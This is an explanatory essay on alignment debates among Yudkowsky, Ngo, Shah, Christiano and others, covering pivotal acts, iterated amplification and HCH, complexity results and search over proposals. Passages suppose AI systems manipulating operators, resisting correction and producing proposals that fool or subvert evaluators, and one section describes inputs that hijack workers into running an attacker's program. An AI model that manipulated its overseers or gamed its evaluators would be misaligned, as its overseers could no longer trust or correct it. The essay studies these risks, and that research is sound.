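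Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow mind might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory that he treated as only mildly out of human reach. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof. In that case, he saw "a plausible though not certain road to saving the world". Developers could try to build a mind that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but the width of its memory and the depth of its search might be enough to find a proof. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. He also thought the outer search might be powerful enough without being reflective, so a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent would plausibly be much easier to build.

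He said that if someone found a pivotal act that consisted only of outputting such proofs, with no need to explain them to people, he would switch to it at once, and that it would trump every other line of research. He added that humanity would still be in danger, and that he didn't know how to build such a prover without killing everybody.

He didn't think mathematics was safe at every level of ability, either. People prove theorems with mental equipment their ancestors used for chipping handaxes and dealing with each other, so an AI that learned mathematics in the same general way might also become good at manipulating people. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on domains like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

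Commenting on the case Ngo wrote up later that month, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. Ngo had expected AIs to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research while still far from general. Such a proof would therefore be consistent with both views, and the two disagree about harder tasks.

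### From given data to experiments

Yudkowsky named three things that make science trickier than theorem-proving. A machine can check a proof, but people usually have to judge a scientific result. Science also involves hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. And on many interpretations, science includes designing experiments, which means searching for ones whose results will distinguish between hypotheses.

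Suppose the fish in a lake are dying from either heat or a pesticide. An analyst with old records can compare hot summers with summers of heavy spraying, but an experimenter has to choose tanks, temperatures and doses for which the two explanations predict different numbers of deaths. Choosing actions by forecasting their effects is goal-directed search by definition, though here the set of actions is small.

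Ngo gave the example of an AI that works from a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky agreed that if an AI had no causal influence on its data, the problem would be missing an important source of danger. He called it "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He added that training might still produce an active scientist inside the model if that were a simple solution. His larger objection was that he knew of no pivotal act that used only the ability to work from existing data.

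Ngo thought that reasoning about one's effects on the world comes in degrees, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the abilities needed to do any of it. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a vast number. The comparison works for vaccines because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first one, but he and Ngo disagreed about whether the same is true of this kind of reasoning.

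Ngo also described an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over that span but forget what it was doing after a week, because nothing in training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky already counted this kind of limit among the tactics he would use to reduce danger, but he doubted it would hold reliably. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked with about 4,000. Information about the past could also leak through whatever the system was allowed to see. Amplification gives each worker a similarly short working life but deliberately passes information between workers, so the tree as a whole is not bound by that limit.

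In a later conversation, which MIRI published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about two models of how discovery happens. In one, scientists work towards a discovery by deliberately forming and testing hypotheses. In the other, the main constraint is flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the consequences. Yudkowsky said flatly that the first model was true and the second false, because insights come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, with intuitions trained by past success and failure. Ngo thought the first model was probably truer of human scientists, but suspected this was partly because evolution had done so little to fit people for science.

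### Protein folding, nanotechnology and the two cars

By 2021, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, and it clearly had no goal of taking over the world. Ngo asked how that task differed from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a lot, because if the two were the same kind of problem, people could perhaps use an AlphaFold 3 to design the nanotechnology, and it would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2.

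Yudkowsky thought inventing nanofactories was a different kind of problem from predicting how proteins fold. Protein folding is a fixed question, with a sequence as input and a shape as output, and biologists had already solved many examples that a network could learn from. There is no such collection of working nanofactories. He argued that inventing them would require discarding old generalisations, finding new ways to represent the problem, working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them. In his view, AlphaFold lacks the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent or use them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems, such as training a second one to make up for missing simulations. Yudkowsky replied that if there aren't enough examples to train the first system, there aren't enough to train another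 system to generate them.

One of Yudkowsky's supporting examples is weaker than he suggested. When Ngo said that people could build early engines without much deep theory, Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Trial and error can achieve a lot when trials are easy to run, so how much deep thought nanotechnology needs depends partly on how easily people can test small pieces of it.

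Yudkowsky thought an AI able to do such work would be dangerous even if the work had nothing to do with people, because whatever can invent a new field of engineering can also work out how to deal with its operators. He asked why something that powerful would not notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. In his analogy, an AI that had only ever driven red cars would still drive a blue one very well if anything pointed it at one. His main evidence was that humans build nuclear power plants even though evolution never selected them for that, only for tasks like making handaxes and outwitting rivals.

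The car example is easy to accept because paint has no effect on driving. It is much less clear how far designing molecules overlaps with manipulating people. AlphaZero used one learning method for Go and chess, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skill at one did not transfer to the other. A nanotechnology AI that knew only physics and chemistry might similarly have no skill at manipulating people. One built on a language model would be more worrying, because it would have been trained on an enormous amount of text about people before it started on molecules.

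Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might build nanotechnology as a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general one. Asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems without being superhuman at manipulating people, he said "Perhaps, but not by default". He described a nanoengineer made of many shallow patterns that never learned the big picture containing humans, and considered it one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance.

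Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter summary of the debate, reversed the car analogy in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a transcript from November 2021. Developers might train an AI to do what people want on tasks where it is too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky objected that tasks powerful enough for a pivotal act would be extremely unlike the training. Shah replied that nobody would expect a robot trained only on blue cars to drive red ones badly, and asked why good behaviour should fail to generalise. Yudkowsky said he expected the optimisation to generalise but not the willingness to accept correction, and referred Shah to Soares's comparison of a plan to a laser. The car analogy alone therefore doesn't establish the danger, because it shows only that abilities generalise. The claim that good intentions don't generalise with them depends on the argument about shutdown.

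### Alignment research

Ngo's preferred pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than nanosystems, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought that anyone who could get an AI to do that safely should first use less advanced alignment technology to perform some other pivotal act.

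In a draft summary of the debate, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people. Yudkowsky corrected this to "just not plausible", because such systems would be dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing". Ngo objected to the word "narrow". He had meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, and he noted that humans are general intelligences too.

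Yudkowsky then asked what safe help with alignment would look like in practice. He suspected people of picturing recipes for nanotechnology when someone asked how powerful the AI was, and a hint to a mathematician when someone asked how safe. Shah and Yudkowsky went on to discuss three concrete assistants that Shah proposed:

- One inspects a neural network and gives its parts names that people can understand.
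- Another rewrites the network as readable Python code.
- A third hunts for inputs that make a model do something people would rate as bad, so that developers can train on them or use them as tests.

Shah thought an AI could do all this by knowing a great deal about how activity inside networks relates to human concepts, without being very general or much of a planner. Yudkowsky distinguished these assistants, which he didn't claim would be lethal, from brilliant AIs that hand over a complete solution, which would be powerful and deadly, and from help with literature reviews, which would be safe but useless for a pivotal act. He said that tools for translating the insides of networks had always been part of the plan, but he expected them to be insufficient because they would give people better evidence that a system was planning to kill them without any way to make it stop. Shah answered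 that the third assistant was meant for changing the system as well as inspecting it.

By the end of this exchange, Shah noted that their main disagreement was over how hard alignment is, not over narrow help. The necessary research sits fairly low on the ladder if good inspection tools and a lot of testing would solve alignment, but near the top if alignment takes a new science of minds. Estimating how much search "alignment research" needs therefore requires a view on how hard alignment is.

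### The room below the danger level

Ngo was willing to suppose that AIs above some level of intelligence would need the kind of thinking that leads them to pursue goals in the world. He thought this level was probably well above human intelligence, and that AIs between the two could help solve alignment. Humans are a misleading guide to where the level lies. They evolved by acting to survive, in social groups that rewarded seeking power. The genome is also too small to pass on much knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world for themselves, which favours general learning over particular skills. Networks trained on mathematics or science face much less of this pressure. Ngo argued that because evolution has hardly optimised brains for science, an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

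Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but said people would overestimate the gap between the two abilities as long as they didn't know what the abilities had in common. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky accepted this too, and said that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would be much more inclined to assume that anything able to see could also hear. We can't infer the size of the gap from either bias.

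Ngo later said he expected AIs without much general intelligence to become better at research than people of low ability, who do have general intelligence. He thought it would then be a strange coincidence if such AIs got stuck in the narrow interval between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by predicting that they would get stuck below the whole human range. He couldn't absolutely rule out an AI that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him. Amplification is a bet on something similar, except that each short thought is supposed to be as good as a person's.

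### Many modest contributions

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejects the assumption made so far that a single pivotal act is needed. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. He also finds many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts politically unrealistic. A laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks ordinary policy influence is more likely to work, though its success would be unusual by historical standards.

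He also expects useful AI before catastrophic AI because developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. By the time an AI can develop nanotechnology, earlier AIs will have done something slightly less impressive. He expects AIs to help in small ways at first, by generating ideas, spotting problems and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research.

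Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how an AI would come to do a very large task. Yudkowsky had dismissed the hope that an AI could practise safe tasks millions of times and then transfer what it learned to building nanotechnology. Christiano instead expects early systems to train on smaller tasks with short feedback loops, and large collaborative projects to combine their abilities, with many humans involved at first and more automation later. To develop a new battery, for example, one system might propose materials, another plan a day's tests and a third look for faults in the results. The project could last three years without any of them having trained on three-year projects. But it would still choose its designs by their results, so dividing the work reduces the search each system must do without removing search from the project as a whole.

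Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree less on this point than they appear to. When Ngo listed training methods that he expected to contribute to general AI, Yudkowsky said he would agree with one of them under an interpretation in which everything depended on the tasks being bounded. He gave iterated amplification no credit, because he thought the technology was unlikely to exist before the world ended.

If many contributions can replace a single pivotal act, only the search required by the most demanding contribution must be below the dangerous level, rather than the search required by the pivotal act. Suppose each contribution removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Twenty of them would leave about 12 per cent of the original risk, though none came close to being pivotal. An amplified system could then be too weak for a pivotal act and still be well worth having, which undermines the objection's assumption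 that a system must be either too weak to be useful or unsafe.

That sum assumes that the contributions are safe and that their effects combine. If each carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster across all twenty would be about 18 per cent. The contributions may also leave the hardest problem untouched. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two much harder ones remain.

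Speed is another difficulty. Christiano partly acknowledges it when he says that AI will accelerate both alignment research and the development of more capable AI. If it doubles the pace of both, ten years of alignment research takes five, but the dangerous systems also arrive in half the time. AI's contributions help only if they speed up alignment more than capabilities or persuade people to slow down. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, suspects that AI could speed up capabilities more. Her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that formal objectives may be much easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research, which would also make training data easier to produce.

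Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act" and prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which could be a single act or a lasting arrangement of many parts. Building one would still be hard. Someone would have to align an AI capable enough to be used in the defence, and she doubts that people can divide the work of creating such a system into small steps and check each separately. In a comment on her review, Yudkowsky said that adjusting systems weak enough to be passively safe, and hoping that their behaviour generalises to dangerous levels of capability, would not solve the problem. He wants humanity to back off and augment its own intelligence first.

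Christiano states most of his disagreements without argument, so his list casts doubt on premise 1 more than it refutes it. Yudkowsky can also restate the objection without a pivotal act. He needs only one indispensable contribution that takes a dangerous amount of search. His best candidate is inventing new concepts in a field with few examples to learn from, because a worker there may have to understand the whole problem before anyone can identify its parts.

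## Whether many short-lived workers can add up to understanding

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky asks how people who each understand very little could together invent something that none of them understands. The question bears on premise 4 of the objection because an amplified system consists of such people. If they can do the work only by running a program they don't understand, their good intentions may have no effect on what the program does.

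### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe what the amplified system would look like before it was distilled into one model. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, with nobody having any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the people outside receive sensible replies in Chinese. Searle used the case to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, so a whole can differ from its parts. He argued that, for the same reason, the man's good intentions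 need not carry over to the room. If the room orders dinner, the man's dislike of fish doesn't affect the order, because he doesn't know he is ordering dinner. Letting him break the rules at will wouldn't help, since he can't tell which changes would stop the room from ordering fish.

The workers live for only a day because distillation needs many examples, and nobody could collect enough if each one took a person a month. Yudkowsky also understood that the first workers would be less capable than an average person. He believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but he wasn't sure that one-day workers of below-average intelligence would ever invent fire or the wheel.

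### An invention without a metaphor

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that such a system couldn't do. He chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. The gradient gives the slope of the error for each weight, and so the direction to move in. It doesn't show how quickly the slope itself changes, which determines how far to move. A full description of that curvature, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses the curvature without writing out this table. With *w* for the current weights, *g* for the gradient, *v* for a direction and *ε* for a tiny distance, the curvature along *v* is approximately

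*Hv* ≈ (*g*(*w* + *εv*) − *g*(*w*)) / *ε*.

Two gradient calculations give the curvature in one direction, and a standard procedure can combine a series of such results into a good step.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no simple everyday picture, though he admitted it was slightly obsolete. People can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

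The workers in Yudkowsky's test case are clever but start the day knowing only arithmetic. They can understand algebra by the end of the day, when their time runs out. Yudkowsky asked how copies of such a worker could invent the method without just operating a Turing machine that runs an AGI. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. People who know nothing about a program can run it this way, and Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine.

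One day is too short for any worker to understand the idea. Without that understanding, the workers are blindly running a larger program whose aims they can't check.

People can sometimes do work safely without understanding it. In the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony produced enormous tables of logarithms for the French government with several dozen people who mostly added and subtracted. They didn't need to understand logarithms, because a few mathematicians had chosen the formulas and skilled calculators had turned them into worksheets. Workers who know only arithmetic could work through the equation above in the same way. But Yudkowsky's test requires inventing the equation, and his bureaucracy has no mathematicians at the top.

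Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break even this kind of task into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors", switches in a machine that does the real thinking. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, he expected only partial demonstrations, in which people would stand in for some branches of the tree and spell them out only when challenged. Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and he said he thought not. He reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, but said it was "much slower than I had hoped".

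### Where misalignment would come from

Christiano also disputed that a system is dangerous because its workers can't see what the whole is doing. He had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, not just from putting parts together, and his plan was meant to keep those pressures out of every cycle. The man in the Chinese Room, for example, would risk unknowingly ordering fish he didn't want only if something had selected rules that order it.

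One commenter called this self-delusion, since even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employer's. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was a goal he didn't claim to have achieved. He thought employees were a poor comparison because evolution and everything they have learned push them to pursue their own ends. He listed several ways the pressure might return. People in the tree might optimise deliberately to keep up with competitors and fail to align what they built. A worker might occasionally start pursuing a harmful goal. Ideas might also spread regardless of their merit. For example, an answer that ended "pass this advice to everyone you consult" could multiply through the tree.

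He agreed with Yudkowsky that well-meaning workers can together carry out harmful optimization, and that amplification would then be "back to square one". He said they disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking.

Another reader pointed out that companies already produce results beyond any employee's ability and are only moderately misaligned. The reader explained this by saying that executives have a fairly good idea of the whole picture, even if they know few of the details. This suggests a possible way out of Yudkowsky's dilemma, since someone at the top may not need to understand the invention itself if they understand its purpose and effects. This argument is less reassuring for an entirely new field, where even a rough overview may depend on concepts that nobody in the tree has.

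Christiano's answer also leaves open where the new concepts would come from. If the workers can't think of one, they can mechanically try many candidates and keep whichever predicts best. He acknowledged that a theory found this way might be an optimizer with its own aims. But it would have to reason about how to subvert the system, and he thought workers could detect this reasoning if they could divide up the task of understanding it. They wouldn't need to understand the theory completely, but they would still have to recognise any plan in it to subvert the system.

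### How long a worker needs

In the comments, Christiano and a commenter also discussed how short a worker's life could be. The commenter doubted that anyone could safely divide a problem that would take a scientist of John von Neumann's calibre a year, such as working out how to upload a person and run the copy at 10,000 times normal speed. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist with a week, unless they acted like transistors in a computer.

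Those ten million scientists would have about 190 years of thinking time between them, so they wouldn't fail for lack of total time. The commenter thought they would fail because every newcomer has to learn what the others have found. If this takes a day or two, someone with a week can still add to it, but someone with half an hour can't. The knowledge then has to stay scattered among people who don't understand it.

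A worker can do new work only in the hours left after catching up on earlier work. If catching up takes 12 hours, someone with a 40-hour week has 28 hours left, while someone with an eight-hour day has none, and adding more people with eight-hour days doesn't change that. Yudkowsky's worker, who spends the whole day getting from arithmetic to algebra, also has no time left for new work. Good textbooks reduce the time needed to catch up, but it tends to grow as findings accumulate.

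This calculation assumes that a worker must learn everything before contributing anything. Christiano thought people could divide the knowledge as well as the work. His example was a theory that reality is the only thing satisfying both constraints A and B. One person would be responsible for A and another for B, and the person combining them would need to know only that there were two constraints. He asked what someone could do with a theory in their head that a group holding it in pieces could not.

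One objection is that people have skills they can't explain. A radiologist may recognise a tumour on a scan without being able to say how, and workers who each see a few square millimetres can't reproduce that judgment. Christiano accepted this limit, crediting Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, with a tight argument for it, and said amplification would have to relearn such skills from data. He was more interested in whether people who had never acquired a skill could still reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by reasoning in small steps, given all the data they needed.

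### Knowledge too wide to hand over

Another commenter argued that some problems have a "wide" state, meaning that whoever continues the work needs to know a lot about what has already happened. For example, a person looking for the best solution to a hard numerical problem uses the current position, the places already tried and earlier judgments about where to look. The commenter contrasted this with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of nutritional limits. There, a single table of numbers records everything that matters, so one worker can carry out a step, hand over the table and leave. But the commenter thought people already understood such a simple process well enough not to worry about it.

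The commenter thought creative science and engineering were much more likely to have a wide state. A scientist might spend a week catching up on everything that had happened so far and be replaced before adding anything, and the next scientist might do the same. In the earlier sum, this means *c* has reached *L*.

Vaniver (2019), in a post on his remaining doubts about Christiano's approach, made a similar objection. He suspected that big thoughts require big contexts, but considered this a question for experiments. If answers can be at most a page long, nobody can receive a 300-page report of detailed instructions. Workers could assemble one from pages that others had written, but nobody would oversee the whole report, and errors could go unnoticed. He also pointed out that workers on separate branches of the tree can't talk to one another, whereas people designing a car revise each part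 as they learn what the other parts require. A shared notebook would help, but he thought it would weaken the guarantee that operators can see everything that passes between workers.

Christiano's answer in 2018 was that state, like the work itself, can be spread over many workers. No worker has to hold all of it, provided that each knows whom to ask for the missing piece. He called this an open question that he wanted to settle. He was less concerned about connections between branches, because a worker who needs a result from another branch can have that whole branch worked out again. This repeats an enormous amount of work, but he didn't intend the full tree to be fast, since distillation replaces nearly all of it.

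In the car example, repeating work can make up for the missing connection if the dependence runs one way. The person designing the brakes can have someone work out the engine's weight again. If the engine's weight also depends on the brakes, someone has to propose values for both and revise them until they are consistent. A tree can do this too by including the current values in each new question, but the question gets longer with every part that affects the others.

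Christiano also argued that anything people can formalise can be divided. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested calculus as an example of knowledge that short-lived workers couldn't share. Christiano replied that once people have written the rules down, each worker can apply one rule to one line. Intuition is then only a faster way to reach what the formal rules would reach, and amplification works well in that situation.

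This argument is convincing for using calculus but much less so for discovering it. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians didn't give it a rigorous foundation until the nineteenth, so for well over a century people extended a theory they couldn't fully formalise. If new ideas usually begin this way, workers who can share only what they have formalised will miss the most creative stage. Christiano also noted that purely formal work brings back the difficulty of telling whether a theory has aims of its own.

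### A formula that a million workers can decide

One formal problem shows clearly how simple workers can produce an answer that none of them could find alone. It is to decide whether a statement of this form is true:

∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ ∃*x*₄ … ∀*x*₁₉ ∃*x*₂₀ *φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*₂₀)

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". Each of the 20 variables can be true or false, and *φ* is a condition that anyone can check once all 20 have values. The order of the symbols matters. "For all *x* there exists a *y* that differs from *x*" is true, because *y* can be the opposite of *x*. "There exists a *y* that differs from all *x*" is false, because no single value differs from both true and false.

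Anna receives the whole statement and deals only with *x*₁. She asks one copy of the model whether the rest holds when *x*₁ is true, and another whether it holds when *x*₁ is false. Since her symbol is ∀, she answers "true" only if both copies do. The workers below her deal with *x*₂, whose symbol is ∃, so each answers "true" if at least one of the two replies it gets is "true". After 20 levels the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. At each leaf, a worker sees a value for every variable and checks *φ*.

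Each worker fills in a value, asks two questions and combines the replies by a fixed rule. No single worker searches, but the tree as a whole is an exhaustive search because it tries every combination of values. The statement also describes a game between two players. One chooses the ∀ variables and tries to make *φ* false, while the other chooses the ∃ variables and tries to make it true. The statement is true exactly when the ∃ player has a strategy that wins whatever the other player chooses. If the ∃ workers also record which value succeeded, their records contain that strategy.

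This supports premise 4, because splitting the work into small steps has not removed the search. The meaning of the variables determines what the workers are searching for. Suppose the ∀ variables stand for a purchasing committee's possible replies, the ∃ variables stand for what a salesman says next, and *φ* is true when the committee signs the contract. If the statement is true, the workers have found a script that gets a signature however the committee replies, even though they have seen only ones and zeros. As with the letters about the wind farm, the script may contain lies.

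The example also supports Christiano's point that composition alone does not create a hostile aim, since nothing has trained the workers to care whether the committee signs. Whoever wrote *φ* decided what counts as winning and which moves are available, and an auditor can check any answer against the two below it. So the search is dangerous only if the problem it solves is dangerous. A person can judge that by reading *φ* if it is short, but not if it is millions of lines long and was written by a program to model a real committee.

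### What the complexity results prove

Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE sets the same kind of limit on memory but none on time.

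The formula problem belongs to PSPACE because one person could work through the whole tree alone, one branch at a time, keeping notes only on the 21 questions from the top to the current leaf. With 60 variables, the notes would cover only 61 questions, but the tree would have more than 10¹⁸ leaves, and checking one per second would take about 36 billion years. The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, because every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into such a formula. An ideal HCH whose workers each do only polynomial-time work can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

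Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis for debate, a proposal in which AIs argue before a human judge. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended it to amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He modelled the human as a polynomial-time program that can consult the model, and asked which problems the human could get an optimal model to answer correctly, even if the human couldn't verify the answers. His results are lower bounds, so a proposal may do more than he proved.

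They depend on how much the workers can pass to one another:

| Version of HCH | What a worker can pass on | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, first proof | A message of polynomial length | PSPACE |
| Weak, later proof | The same | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Strong | Pointers to text of any length | R: every yes-or-no problem that some program always settles |

In his first proof for weak HCH, each worker carries out one step of a Turing machine and passes the whole tape to the next worker, so the tape has to fit in a message. The later proof, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), removes that limit. Workers instead ask what symbol was in a particular place on the tape after a particular step, and each answer depends on only a few answers about the step before. A question about step one trillion is short, because the number has only 13 digits, but the chain of questions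 beneath it is a trillion steps long. In strong HCH, a worker can point to a tape of any length and change one symbol without reading the rest.

These proofs show that spreading state over many workers can succeed even when no worker could read all of it. They answer the wide-state objection in principle for problems with exact rules, but they don't answer Yudkowsky's Hessian-free example, because every proof begins with a known Turing machine for the problem and has the workers carry out its rules. Yudkowsky had already granted that workers could do this, and asked what they could do without such a machine. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* observed that a problem can be in P even though nobody knows how to solve it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very fast, but someone has to find the proof before the program can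 be written.

Other commenters questioned how the proofs model a human. One pointed out that people can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P, yet can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, not the size at which a person runs out of time and attention. The same commenter didn't expect amplified systems to work by simulating Turing machines, and so found these proofs less persuasive than the original proof for debate, which resembles how debate would work in practice.

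Another objection is that if people can't build a machine that solves problems far outside P, they can't train the ideal model that the proofs describe, so safety arguments about that model needn't apply to a real one. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't necessarily apply, but thought this only meant that developers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. Even if each worker in the 20-variable tree made only one mistake per million questions, a full run would contain about two mistakes on average, and a single mistake can sometimes change the answer at the top.

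The ability to run any program also creates a security problem. An input might contain instructions that lead honest workers, step by step, to run an attacker's program. Developers can arrange the workers so that they don't follow such instructions, but ordinary software shows how hard this is to guarantee. Attackers can take over a program without adding code, by making it run fragments of its own code in a new order. Giving each worker only a small part of the input makes individual workers harder to manipulate, but also makes them less likely to notice what the whole tree is computing.

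## Christiano's reply: dividing search into proposals and checks

Christiano accepts that an amplified system may have to search, but he focuses on whose goals the search serves and how well the system checks what it finds. In *Implicit consequentialism*, he called a machine with no goals beyond its user's the best case, then listed problems with it. There is a risk of hidden optimisation inside the machine, users reason imperfectly, and they may want the AI to do things they couldn't do themselves. He hoped that people and AI systems could form teams that share human preferences and see further ahead than the individual systems they oversee.

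The wish to go beyond the user matters most for pivotal acts, because something other than the user then has to supply the ideas.

### Replacing insight with search

People sometimes solve a problem in a single leap and can't say how they did it, which leaves nothing for workers to divide into steps. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano conceded that an amplified system might have to replace such leaps with brute force. It would generate many candidate solutions, perhaps by sampling the kinds of ideas people have, and evaluate each one. He added that this is a powerful optimisation and might produce a candidate that attacks the evaluator.

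Suppose a company wants a better artificial heart valve. The system generates ten million one-page designs. For each page, a tree of workers estimates how much the valve would leak, how long it would last and how likely it is to cause clots, and the system picks the design with the best combined score. One page might describe a poor valve but give a pressure in units that the workers misread, so they rate it far too highly and the system picks it. An attack here means any proposal that is chosen because of a flaw in the evaluator, so this page counts as one even though it came up by chance and nobody wrote it to deceive the workers.

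Christiano said this approach only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating one. He had some reasons to think secure evaluation is easier. One was that the evaluator can be much larger than the search. For example, generating a page might take one call to a model, while judging it could take a million calls to workers who examine each claim from many sides.

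He also argued that the searches needed inside the evaluation get easier. If a brute-force search finds a theory with aims of its own, the evaluator only has to repeat the searches that the theory uses to make sense of the world, which are easier than the search that found the theory. Checking one search therefore doesn't require another equally hard search that would also need checking.

This argument works for candidates that plan. The misleading page about the valve contains no planning, so the evaluator can't catch it by looking for hostile reasoning. The evaluator has to avoid the mistake about units.

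A commenter objected that the workers would need some way to cover all the possible solutions, and Christiano replied that they could pick candidates at random. The commenter also pointed out that a more selective search can avoid dangerous regions from the start, whereas brute force relies entirely on the final check.

The commenter's main complaint was that the workers' good intentions stop mattering. If they all do their jobs faithfully, the result depends on whether search was the right method and whether the scores are good. Getting both right seemed to the commenter just as hard as solving the ordinary alignment problem.

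### How much selection an evaluator can survive

Let *p* be the share of proposals that fool the evaluator and outscore every honest proposal. If the system draws *n* proposals independently and picks the best, it fails whenever at least one of them is an attack. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of proposals that are attacks | Failure rate, best of 1,000 | Failure rate, best of 10 million |
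|---|---|---|
| One in a million | About 0.1% | About 99.995% |
| One in a trillion | About one run in a billion | About one run in 100,000 |

If one proposal in a million is an attack, a search over 1,000 proposals is fairly safe, but a search over ten million almost always picks an attack. Both searches use the same evaluator and workers, none of which has a bad aim, and differ only in the strength of the selection. An auditor who tested the evaluator on 1,000 random proposals would probably find nothing wrong with it.

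The extra search may also gain less than expected. If the true quality of honest proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten million about 5.3. Searching 10,000 times as many proposals therefore adds about two standard deviations but raises the risk from one in a thousand to near certainty. The extra search is more worthwhile if a few rare ideas are far more valuable than the rest, as may be true of inventions.

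Developers can limit the selection directly by having the system choose at random from the top 0.1 per cent of proposals instead of taking the single best one. This method is called quantilizing. If one proposal in a million is an attack, attacks make up about one in a thousand of that top group, so the risk stays near 0.1 per cent however many proposals the system draws. But the result is only a typical member of the top 0.1 per cent, and a pivotal act might need something much rarer.

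All these figures are for a proposal generator that has no information about the evaluator. If the generator learns which kinds of pages score well, *p* rises as the search goes on.

### Making failures rarer

Christiano's remedies are meant to make *p* extremely small. In October 2016 he proposed reliability amplification, which deals with workers who occasionally fail at random. If an answer depends on ten workers and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving a reply that ruins it, the answer fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. Without this remedy, failure would be almost certain after a few rounds of amplification.

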